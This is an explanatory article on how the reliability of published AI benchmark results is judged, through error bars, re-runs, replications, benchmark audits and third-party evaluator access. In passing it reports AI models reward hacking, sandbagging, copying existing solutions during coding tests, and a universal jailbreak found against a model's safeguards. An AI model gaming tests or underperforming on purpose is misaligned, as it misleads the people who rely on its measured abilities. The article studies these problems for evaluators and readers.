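# How the reliability of published AI capability evaluations is graded, labelled and communicated to readers

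## What a published evaluation result is, and why outsiders often cannot check it

An AI capability evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do, such as repair faulty software or answer chemistry questions. The term covers the tasks, the set-up, the scoring and the tester's report. Companies that build models publish results when they release a product, and government institutes, universities and specialist testing firms publish their own. Few readers can repeat the tests, so they have to judge how far to trust a result from what its publisher tells them, such as a note on who ran the test, a rating, a probability word or a "verified" mark. Intelligence analysts and medical reviewers have used such devices for decades, but AI testers have few settled practices. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology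 (NIST) issued in early 2026, described consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluation as "only beginning to emerge".

### What stands behind one score

Suppose a developer announces that its new model scores 80% on a benchmark of 200 questions. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare models. The word "evaluation" is used in two ways. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the US, the UK and the EU, uses it for the set of tasks alone. A footnote adds that others call this a benchmark and use "evaluation" for the whole activity. The wider sense is more useful for judging reliability, because much of what affects a score is separate from the questions.

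To check a result, a reader first needs to know exactly which model was tested. One product name can cover several versions, each with a setting for how long the model reasons before it answers, and with safeguards that the tester may have switched on or off. Where outside companies host a model, the choice of host can also affect the result. *Why benchmarking is hard*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, describes hosts that cut answers short and one where the reasoning setting never reached the model, so that a model tested at three reasoning levels performed the same at all three.

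The model runs inside a harness, which consists of the prompts, tools, memory, limits on time and tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), and the code that extracts the answer. Harnesses can differ even for a plain multiple-choice test. Epoch AI compared four public implementations of GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions, and found that each used differently worded instructions. Their default temperatures, which control how much chance enters the model's choice of words, ranged from 0 to 1.

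Elicitation is the effort a tester makes to draw out a model's best performance, such as trying fifty prompts instead of one. With too little effort, the 80% understates what the model can do. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers, therefore treats a capability claim that omits its elicitation as a claim only about a testing configuration. The 80% can also overstate the model's ability if the developer tuned its prompts on the same 200 questions it reported, because part of the score then reflects the tuning. The International Network ranks this among the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation, and advises testers to tune on one set of questions and report on another.

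The score also depends on how many attempts the tester allows. A model that solves a certain problem half the time will average half a point on it if the tester counts a single try, and three quarters of a point if the tester gives credit when either of two independent tries succeeds. The tester must also decide how to score the answers. A short program may pick out the chosen letter, a test suite may run the model's code, or a second language model may act as judge, and the choice of judge can change the result. Finally, the developer may have left some questions out. OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, when it tested its o3 and o4-mini models, because of infrastructure problems. If the fictional developer had dropped ten questions and scored 80% on the remaining 190, the result on all 200 could be anywhere from 76% to 81%.

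### The margin of error, and what it omits

Even with every one of these choices fixed, 200 questions make a small sample. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger pool of similar ones. The standard error of a right-or-wrong score then follows from a textbook formula, where p is the share of correct answers and n the number of questions:

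SE = √(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.80 × 0.20/200) ≈ 0.028

The standard error is 2.8 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the score, from roughly 74% to 86%.

Suppose a second model scores 84% on the same questions. If the errors in the two scores are treated as independent, the standard error of the gap is 3.8 points, so chance alone could easily produce a 4-point lead. Miller recommends comparing the models question by question, because models tend to get the same questions wrong. If their scores have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error falls to about 2.7 points, but the lead is still not statistically significant.

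A report should also state which kind of accuracy its interval describes. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the particular questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider universe of similar questions. The simple formula gives a sound interval for generalized accuracy and an unnecessarily wide one for benchmark accuracy. It also assumes that the questions are independent. Reading tests often ask many questions about one passage, and on one such test, DROP, Miller found that allowing for this tripled the standard error. The same ratio would widen the fictional interval to about 63% to 97%. Good elicitation practice also reduces precision. A tester who followed the International Network's rule of thumb and kept 20 to 30% of the questions for the final run would report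 on only 40 to 60 of the 200, and with 50 questions the interval runs from 69% to 91%.

The calculations above cover only sampling error. Other errors push the score in the same direction however many questions the tester adds, and OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) lists the main ones. Scores rise through contamination, where the questions or answers were in the model's training data or the model can look them up during the test, and through reward hacking, where a model exploits a flaw in the task or the scorer to get credit without doing the work. Scores fall when a model refuses to answer, underperforms on purpose (sandbagging), or faces questions that nobody could answer correctly because the answer key is wrong or a file is missing. These effects can be far larger than sampling error. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, estimates a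 model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes at a stated success rate. It first put the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from reward hacking, and without those the estimate dropped to about 6 hours.

Some of these errors have nothing to do with the model. Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark for AI agents, under six allocations of computing resources. If the test machine stops a task as soon as it exceeds its memory allowance, a brief spike in memory use can end a run that would otherwise have succeeded, and the run counts as a failure by the model.

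### Four questions in the word "reliable"

People who ask whether the 80% is reliable may have any of four questions in mind, and the answers can differ.

Outsiders may want to know whether the same test would give the same number. A re-run, in which someone else tests the same model on the same benchmark, settles that. GPQA Diamond does fairly well here. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and the temperature for gpt-oss, a model that OpenAI has released for anyone to run, the average score moved between 74% and 80%. Chance could explain a spread of that size on the benchmark's 198 questions. Epoch AI also found that the scores developers report on this benchmark match those from independent runs.

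Checking whether a fresh test would support the same claim requires a replication, with new tasks or a different method, rather than a re-run. A contaminated score can persist through any number of re-runs, because the outsider's copy of the model was trained on the same test questions as the developer's.

Validity is how well a test measures the capability it is said to measure. Construct validity is whether the tasks capture the concept, and external validity is whether the result holds outside test conditions. In a statistical analysis of 22 models, NIST found only a weak relationship between how hard a GPQA Diamond question was for the models and how hard its writer had rated it. People and models may find different things difficult, or the writers' ratings may have been off. In either case, a reader who takes 80% on such a test to mean "about as good as a strong graduate student" has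 inferred more than the score supports.

The last question is whether the party reporting the result had a reason to distort it. A developer benefits from a high score in coding but may prefer a low one on a test of help with biological weapons, where a high score can lead to costly safeguards or delay a release. Outside testers have interests too. Epoch AI, for example, disclosed that OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to model hosts, had paid for the experiments on OpenRouter's own platform. Such interests give readers a reason to look for a score from a second party, though they do not prove distortion. A second score is seldom available. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, gathered about 100,000 published results and found that only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs.

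### What stands in the way of checking

A second reporter needs the model, the questions, the harness and enough money, and any of these may be out of reach.

Some models are never released to the public. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reported that OpenAI abandoned the planned rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. Ordinary customers therefore cannot test whatever the company measured in-house. The same problem arises when a developer retires an older model.

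Some evaluators deliberately keep their test questions private. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that ranks models by a composite index, added more private test sets to that index in September 2026 "to prevent gaming". Secrecy protects the questions from contamination, but it stops outsiders from finding errors in the answer key. Some testers are looking for ways to address this problem. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced a Google DeepMind pilot that uses cryptographically secure environments to build trust in benchmark results for proprietary models. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, NIST has started a programme that tests models on unseen data, beginning with models that handle both images and text.

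Testers have a stronger reason to withhold details when the content is hazardous. A test of whether a model can help someone make a weapon may contain instructions for making one. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* advises testers to withhold such material from the public and to explain how they built and validated the test instead. Developers may also withhold details of their method. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) found that developers' reports on chemical and biological tests often lack a detailed account of elicitation. It offered two possible explanations, that the details might help attackers or that they might be commercially valuable, but an outsider cannot tell which applies.

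Many checks are allowed but too expensive for outsiders to run. GPQA Diamond is a short multiple-choice test, and testers usually run it between 8 and 32 times and average the scores. Epoch AI ran it only four times in its comparison of hosts, to save money. Agentic tests, in which a model works through many steps with tools, can cost far more. The UK's AI Security Institute has given models budgets of up to 100 million tokens in a simulated cyberattack, and their performance was still improving at the limit, so an outsider who could only afford a smaller budget would not be repeating the same test.

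An outsider who has the money to re-run an evaluation may still not know what to run. In the collection Reuel and colleagues assembled, no result on an agentic benchmark included a description of the evaluation plan or a statement of its limits. They also examined 180 cases where a developer and an outside tester had each reported on the same model and benchmark. The outside testers had filled in 16.6% of the basic fields needed for a re-run, and the developers had filled in none. Even when outsiders know which harness was used, they may not have access to it. Live Science reported that GPT-6 Astra's headline score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle environments, depended on a proprietary harness that rival developers cannot use. The model scored 62.7% with the benchmark's standard harness, according to the same report.

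Finally, some of the evidence never leaves the company. In November 2026 OpenAI named four outside assessors for its internal models. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the terms for one of them, Apollo Research, let OpenAI withhold information on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical infeasibility, and choose which staff members the assessors can speak to. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.

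### Who reads the figures, and what they see

Journalists decide whether to repeat a score and what to print beside it. Officials decide whether a model needs more testing or stronger safeguards before release. In the EU, developers are asked under a code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that their evaluations are valid and reproducible. Buyers want to know whether a system will do the job they need done. The International Network gives the example of a firm that screens job applicants, which may care more about missing strong candidates than about letting weak ones through. A single accuracy figure does not distinguish between these two errors. Other researchers use scores to compare methods and choose what to build on.

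These readers do not all want the same information. When Reuel and colleagues interviewed 12 evaluators, engineers and policy specialists, nearly all the technical evaluators asked whether someone else could reproduce a score. Every policy participant wanted to know who had reported the score and said that people in their position have little time to piece together technical details.

A grade is a judgement about evidence. Someone who examined the fictional 80% might grade it as weak because it rests on a single test by an interested party, with an undescribed harness and no re-run. A label is what the reader sees: a letter, a tick, the word "unverified", a sentence under the chart, or nothing. Reuel and colleagues' system gives different readers different labels for the same finding. Where a report omits the test settings, researchers see a list of the missing fields, while other readers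 see the sentence "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." The system assigns no letter grade in either case. A careful grade can fail to inform readers if they overlook or misread its label, and a tick that they notice and trust may mean only that someone checked the arithmetic.

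## Re-running and replication by outsiders, and what they have found

Outsiders can check a published score in several ways, from regrading the model's original answers to writing a new test. A check that replaces more of the original test can usually catch more kinds of error, but it can miss faults that a smaller check would find. The checks below are therefore ranked only roughly, from weakest to strongest.

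### Five degrees of outside checking

The easiest check is re-scoring, which needs no access to the model. Some testers, including Epoch AI for several of the benchmarks it runs, publish transcripts showing the model's answers and the mark each received, so anyone can mark them again. Re-scoring catches faults in the marking. Yi-34B-Chat, an older model, averaged 15% on GPQA Diamond, below the 25% expected from guessing blindly among the four options. The model often put its answer in the wrong format, and the scoring program gave no credit for those answers.

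Outsiders can also re-score runs by a different standard. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of open-source software reviewed patches that AI agents had written in Epoch AI's stored runs of SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers would have rejected many of the patches that had passed the automated tests. But re-scoring cannot show whether the original tester ran the model five times and published only the best run.

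An outsider who re-runs the model in the developer's own harness can catch that kind of selection, along with lucky runs, arithmetic slips and settings the developer forgot to report. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a US nonprofit, did this for three of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 models on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of 731 programming tasks. Its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* gives scores 0.3 to 3.7 points below OpenAI's. But if the harness gives the model an unfair advantage, the re-run has the same advantage.

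Outsiders who run the model in their own harness remove that advantage and show how much the score depends on the developer's set-up. If they get a lower score, it is hard to tell whether the developer exaggerated or the outsiders did a worse job of elicitation.

None of these checks can reliably detect contamination. For that, an outsider needs questions, or at least answers, that the developer has never had. Epoch AI holds back some of each for FrontierMath, its set of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owns the original 300 problems. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that OpenAI has all 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3 but only 237 of the solutions, and 28 of the 48 private problems in Tier 4, the hardest group.

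On Tiers 1–3 of FrontierMath, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the rest, which is the pattern that contamination would produce. On Tier 4 it did worse on the problems OpenAI had, solving 25% of them and 55% of the others. Epoch AI found neither difference statistically significant. Only 53 solutions in Tiers 1–3 were held out, so chance could explain any gap there below about 15 points.

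The strongest check is replication with new tasks, because developers can tailor a model to a benchmark without training on its questions. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) describes the suspicion that developers do this for SWE-bench, the coding benchmark from which SWE-bench Verified comes, by picking training examples that closely resemble its tasks, and that the effect is similar to memorisation. Hidden questions of the same type would not expose this practice, but a coding test with a different design might.

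New tasks may be harder or easier than the old ones, so a lower score on them does not prove that the developer misreported anything. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) addresses this problem with a statistical model that estimates the capabilities of AI models from their scores on many benchmarks. The paper compares estimates from benchmarks on which a leading developer has published a score with estimates from the others. If developers tuned their models to the tests they report, the models should look better on the first group. The paper found no statistically significant evidence of this, but one published score from one developer was enough to put a benchmark in the first group, and this loose definition could hide a real effect.

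### Stated and measured scores on GPQA Diamond

Epoch AI has also compared developers' published scores on GPQA Diamond with its own results. For each of eight developers, it used the best-performing model it had tested on that benchmark. All scores and gaps below are in percentage points.

| Model | Stated score | Epoch AI's score | Standard error | Gap | z | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | 2.2 | +1.2 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
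| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | 3.2 | +1.7 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | 3.2 | −0.2 | −0.06 | 0.95 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | 2.8 | +2.8 | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | 2.0 | +0.5 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | 2.6 | +1.6 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | 2.7 | +0.4 | 0.15 | 0.88 |
| Mistral Large 2407 | 48.6 | 51.3 | 2.7 | −2.7 | −1.00 | 0.32 |

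The z-test divides the gap by Epoch AI's standard error. For GPT-5:

z = (85.7 − 84.5)/2.2 ≈ 0.55

The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large, in either direction, if the two scores differed only by chance. For GPT-5 it is 59%. A p-value below 5% is conventionally considered statistically significant, and none of the eight is close to that threshold. Epoch AI concluded that systematic over-estimation appears to be rare. It also found no sign that developers had used majority voting, in which a tester asks each question many times and submits the most common answer.

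The table supports a weaker conclusion than that. To begin with, Mistral did not report a score for its model, so Epoch AI used a third-party evaluator's figure that the company had endorsed. That leaves seven developer-reported results, and six of the seven are higher than Epoch AI's. If gaps in either direction were equally likely, at least six of seven would fall on the same side about one time in eight. The mean gap for the seven is +1.1 points. If their errors are independent, the standard error of that mean is

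√(2.2² + 3.2² + 3.2² + 2.8² + 2.0² + 2.6² + 2.7²)/7 ≈ 1.0

and the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.9 to +3.1 points. The data are compatible with no inflation at all and with an average inflation of three points.

For a single model, the test can detect only large gaps. GPT-5's stated score would have had to exceed Epoch AI's by about 4.3 points (1.96 × 2.2) for the difference to be significant. For Claude Opus 4.1 and DeepSeek R1, the threshold is about 6.3 points.

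The standard error may also be too large for this purpose. Epoch AI calculates it by Miller's method, which accounts for chance in which questions were included in the test. But the developer and Epoch AI used the same 198 questions, so that source of error should largely cancel out of the gap between their scores, leaving mostly the variation between runs. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, cites results from the project behind the open model Olmo 3, where repeated runs with a fixed set-up had standard deviations between 0.25 and 1.5 points on most tests. Compared with that variation, the 2.8-point gap for Llama 4 Maverick looks more like a real difference, though a different prompt could explain it as easily as inflation. The question-by-question comparison that Miller recommends would be a more sensitive test, but an outsider would need the developer's transcripts.

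Epoch AI has found at least one large gap between a developer's score and its own on this benchmark. Anthropic claimed 65% for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI measured 55% over 16 runs, with a margin of 3 points. If that margin is one standard error, the same z-test gives a z-score of 3.3 and a p-value of about 0.001. The model is missing from the table because Epoch AI included only one model per developer. Epoch AI attributes the gap to different settings, and adds that testers often don't report the prompt and temperature that would explain such a gap. In *GPQA-Diamond Benchmark Results*, a user on Google's developer forum similarly reports scores 3 to 4 points below Google's stated 82.8% and 86.4% for two Gemini models, and asks how Google ran the test.

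An inflated score would also be most likely to be caught on a benchmark like GPQA Diamond, because the questions are public, the test is cheap to run, and many outsiders run it. Close agreement between developers' and outsiders' results there is therefore weak evidence about scores from private tests or expensive agentic ones.

### How far honest differences in set-up move a score

Scores can differ more on agentic benchmarks, because the harness also supplies the model's tools. On SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI found that switching the harness alone changed the score by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 points for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Outside testers also change their own harnesses. According to its *SWE-bench Verified* results page, Epoch AI made a major upgrade in February 2026, so its scores from before and after that date are not directly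 comparable.

CAIS's results on SWE-Bench Pro show the effect across two developers. CAIS ran every model in Terminus-2, a harness that gives the model a command line and no special tools, and also re-ran OpenAI's models in Codex CLI, OpenAI's own coding tool.

| Model | Stated score (%) | CAIS, Codex CLI (%) | CAIS, Terminus-2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 57.7 | 54.7 | 50.5 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.4 | 50.7 | 38.3 |
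| GPT-5.4 nano | 52.4 | 52.1 | 37.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.4 | – | 56.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.6 | – | 51.4 |

GPT-5.4 beats Claude Opus 4.6 by about 4 points on the stated scores but trails it by about 6 in the common harness. Both comparisons are honest, but the stated scores are closer to what customers get from each company's product, while the common harness isolates the model. Most of the gap between OpenAI's 54.4% for GPT-5.4 mini and CAIS's 38.3% disappears when CAIS uses OpenAI's harness, so the gap does not by itself show that OpenAI inflated its score. CAIS also blocked two routes by which an agent could look up the existing solution to a task. If OpenAI's run left those routes open, cheating may account for some of the remaining gap.

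Scores also vary with the company that hosts the model. Epoch AI compared hosts on GPQA Diamond, keeping everything else constant, and found differences for every open model it ran, by amounts that varied from model to model. Some hosts rejected requests under heavy traffic, and the experiment counted questions still unanswered after repeated attempts as failures, though Epoch AI normally clears such errors before publishing results. Hosts served GLM-4.6, then a new model, noticeably worse than the more established Qwen3. This is a problem for independent testers, who want to publish while a model is new. The software interface can matter as much as the host. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reports a 23-point difference between its own interface and the standard one on tau-bench, in which the model deals with a simulated user.

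Plain question-and-answer tests have produced large gaps as well. Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *Every Eval Ever*, cite scores of 63.7 and 48.8 for Meta's LLaMA 65B on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The difference came from the harness. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, whose author also wrote OpenAI's post on the flaws in SWE-bench Verified, criticizes treating a new number as progress over the last one when the two often come from fundamentally different conditions.

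Using the same evaluation setup does not guarantee the same test either. Batzner and colleagues re-ran three models on fourteen benchmarks from HELM, a public harness, and compared each answer's score with the official record. On one benchmark the two runs had no questions in common, because a change in the data-processing software had reordered the rows from which the harness picked its examples. On another, the official record held only empty answers from the open model Pythia, all marked zero, while the re-run produced real answers that earned some credit. In that case the original run was faulty, which an outsider could not have known from the two averages alone.

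### Larger comparisons

Few results are reported by more than one organisation, so comparisons much larger than Epoch AI's are scarce. Reuel and colleagues assembled a collection in which 181 groups of results contain scores for the same model and metric from more than one organisation. In 94 of these groups, or 52%, the scores diverge by more than their 5% threshold. GPT-5's scores on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, range from 84.7% to 98.9% across three organisations. By another count, only 7.2% of all the model and benchmark pairs reported by more than one party diverge by more than the threshold.

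Neither percentage measures inflation. The threshold is not adjusted for sampling error, so on a short test a divergence could exceed it by chance. Some of the divergences may also be between two outside testers, and a count of disagreements does not show whether the developers' scores were higher.

Research teams provide smaller comparisons when they test rival models. *dQwen3.5* (2026) re-tested competing models and compared the results with 18 scores published by the models' makers. The median difference was about 2 points, but two coding results differed by about 13. One of these was Dream-7B's score on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, which fell from 57.9 to 44.5. The paper attributes both gaps to generating text in one fixed way for every model instead of using each model's released settings.

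A low score for a comparison model makes a team's own model look better, so readers should check comparison scores as carefully as headline ones. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) describes how Chandak and colleagues tried to replicate seven papers that claimed to have improved models' reasoning through reinforcement learning, a training method based on rewards. They did not find the improvements, because the papers had reported scores for the original models that were well below those published elsewhere.

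Developers who copy a rival model's scores from another report avoid the temptation to test it badly, but they end up comparing results from different test set-ups. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. In 22 of them, the developers had copied some or all of their comparison scores from other reports. In eight, the developers re-ran the comparison models under one set-up, and eight reports included some third-party evaluation.

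Ordinary users of open models also find unexplained gaps between published scores and their own. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) found 12 discussions about benchmarks in its sample from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. About half concerned scores that users could not reproduce, often even with the recommended settings. People rarely start a discussion to report that a score matched, so this is weak evidence of how common the problem is.

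### Claims that failed an outside check

In some well-known cases, outside checks have contradicted either a claim or the way a developer presented it.

In September 2024 Matt Shumer, head of the start-up HyperWrite, announced Reflection 70B as the world's best open model. Artificial Analysis tested the released version and found that it did worse than Llama 3.1 70B, the Meta model Shumer had built it on. He blamed a faulty upload, but later uploads did not reach the claimed scores. Because anyone could download the model, an ordinary re-run exposed the problem within days.

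The dispute over OpenAI's o3 was about how the company presented its results. In December 2024 OpenAI said that o3 could solve more than 25% of FrontierMath, while the next-best model solved about 2%. Epoch AI tested the public version in April 2025 and measured about 10%. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower*, a press report, explains that the higher figure probably came from a version that used more computing power than the one OpenAI released. Epoch AI had also used a later and larger set of problems. OpenAI had not hidden the difference entirely, as a comment from Epoch AI's side in *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* points out, because its announcement contained two scores, one of 10% or less and one of 25% or more. The commenter did not know how the higher scores for o3 and the smaller o3-mini were produced, and doubted that the public had any way to obtain them.

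In April 2025 Meta promoted Llama 4 Maverick by citing its second place on Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The entry was an unreleased experimental version tuned for conversation. When the site's operators added the model that Meta had released, it ranked far lower.

Later that month *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a study of the same site by Singh, Nan and colleagues, found that a few developers could test many versions privately and publish only the best result, and that Meta had tried 27 before the Llama 4 launch. The site's operators disputed parts of the study, but the statistical effect of publishing only the best result is easy to calculate. If 27 versions were equally good, the highest-scoring one would be expected to score about two standard errors above their average by luck. Re-running that version would reveal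 that its score had been lucky, but only someone with the site's records could tell how many other versions Meta had tried.

### When a re-run repeats a defective test

Of these checks, only re-scoring with a new standard and replication with new tasks test the benchmark itself. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) called the benchmark increasingly contaminated and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. In July OpenAI retracted that recommendation after an audit of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks.

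In the audit described in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter read the instructions, the tests and past attempts by models, and flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then investigated each flagged task in its software environment, and a researcher made the final judgement, finding 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Five experienced engineers separately reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken, or 34.1%.

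The defects lower some scores and raise others. Some tests require details that are missing from the instructions, so they reject working solutions. Some instructions leave out a requirement or point towards the wrong behaviour. These faults make a model look worse than it is. Other tests check too little, so an incomplete fix passes.

The highest score on the benchmark, 80.3%, corresponds to 587 tasks. By the lower count of defects, only 531 tasks were sound, so at least 56 of the passes were on broken ones. Tests that check too little can explain some of these passes, but by the same count only about 30 tasks, 4.1% of the benchmark, had such tests. In the other cases, the model passed a test that the auditors considered unfair or misleading, whether by luck, from memory or by looking up the original fix. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*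 reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

CAIS's re-run in OpenAI's harness had come within 4 points of the stated scores on this benchmark. The scores agreed because both testers had used the same faulty tasks. People found the faults by reading the tasks. The day after OpenAI's original recommendation, a post on the forum LessWrong titled *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* criticized the choice. A contributor to that page describes an audit of the whole set that found 15 to 24% of the tasks unsolvable, and says the benchmark's maintainers did not reply to a report of the problem.

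FrontierMath had a similar fault, which was harder for outsiders to see because most of the problems are private. Epoch AI estimated at release that 7% of the problems contained errors, and repeated the figure in *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*. In May 2026 it announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The number rose again after human review. The change log in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original 350.

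The correction changed scores by much more than any gap in the GPQA comparison. GPT-5.4 Pro had scored 50% on Tiers 1–3 and 38% on Tier 4. On the corrected set it scored 82% and 59%, according to The Aggregate Digest (2026), a newsletter that compiles benchmark results. Epoch AI corrected or removed 128 of the 300 problems in Tiers 1–3. If a model could get no credit for those problems, its score could not have exceeded about 57%. Errors on this scale could account for most of the rise, though other changes to the test between the two runs may have contributed.

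Rankings changed much less than scores. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that all models scored higher on the corrected set, but in a similar order. The old figures were therefore still nearly as useful for choosing between models, but they were badly misleading about how close AI had come to solving the benchmark. Re-running the old version would not have fixed this.

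## Third-party evaluators: access, independence and levels of assurance

Epoch AI and CAIS could check developers' scores because the models were already available to the public. An outsider who wants to test a model before release, switch off its safeguards or see the company's internal results needs the developer's cooperation. The conditions developers attach to that cooperation limit what a reader can conclude from the evaluator's report.

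### How an outside evaluation runs

An evaluation of an unreleased model usually begins when the developer invites an evaluator, and the two then agree on terms in a private contract. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that the public rarely sees these terms and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, as saying that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

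The developer and the evaluator have to agree on which version of the model to test. Until recently, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), evaluators often tested the final checkpoint, a saved copy of the finished model, shortly before its public release. The evaluator may get the model with its safeguards on or a "helpful-only" version that does not refuse requests. A capability test needs the helpful-only version because refusals lower the score, while a test of the safeguards needs the exact configuration that customers will get.

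The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI's experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a technique for getting round the model's safeguards. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but AISI could not properly test the final configuration. AISI's finding therefore applied to an earlier set of safeguards, and the claim that the released version was secure came from OpenAI.

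Evaluators also differ in how much access they have to the model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels. With black-box access, evaluators send the model questions and read its answers, sometimes along with its written reasoning. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability the model gave to each possible next token, which can make estimates less noisy. With white-box access, evaluators can examine all the model's internal workings and train it further, which may bring out abilities that no prompt would reveal.

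Evaluators often have very little time to test a model. Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues. NPR reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' abilities in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days for GPT-6 Astra, reduced the scope of its assessment, and then got only four. Too little time can lead evaluators to overestimate or underestimate a model's capabilities, but underestimates are especially likely because evaluators may have to stop before fixing a faulty harness or trying a better prompt.

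Some evaluators also see internal data. METR spent 11 weeks of 2026 studying how fast Anthropic was improving its models, and Anthropic gave it information about training and computing power, results from unreleased models and interviews with staff. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR estimated the pace at 1.9 times the earlier one (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), based on an index of benchmarks that Anthropic itself uses. Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7, well within that interval. METR's estimate was higher because it included unreleased models, which nobody outside the company could have tested.

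The developer normally reviews the report before publication. For METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, each company received a private report and decided which of its non-public evidence METR could disclose. METR said the companies "had no editorial control", but control over evidence can matter nearly as much as control over wording. Anthropic removed from the study of its pace most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, and METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on METR's own judgement more than is ideal.

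Some evaluators publish full reports on their own websites. In other cases, the only public account of an evaluation is a passage in the developer's system card, the document that accompanies a new model. NPR notes that such passages can give few details of how the evaluators reached their results.

### Four kinds of evaluator

Government institutes, such as AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), are publicly funded, so they do not lose revenue if a developer dislikes their findings. They still need the developer's permission to test an unreleased model. Transformer also notes that companies do not have to follow the institutes' advice, and its account of GPT-5.5 shows that even an expert government institute may be unable to verify a product's final safeguards.

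Readers cannot tell who paid for a test just from knowing that the evaluator is a nonprofit. METR relies on donations and accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but it discloses that companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and tokens for its evaluations, research and engineering. Other nonprofits may charge for their work.

A commercial contractor can bring staff and auditing experience that small nonprofits lack. It also has more to lose from offending a client, particularly if it also sells the client other services or resells its products. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, whose evaluators would work inside the company. Accenture already had a separate agreement to promote Anthropic's tools to businesses, and neither company's press release addressed the potential conflict, according to NPR. Brundage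 and colleagues call for urgent work on payment models that would make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

Testers who use only the public interface need no invitation and can publish what they like. Epoch AI and CAIS often work this way, as do many academics. But Charnock and colleagues explain that the product's safeguards can hide what the underlying model can do, and that request limits may leave the tester with too small a sample. These testers also start after release, when customers already have access to any dangerous capability.

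### Independent of what?

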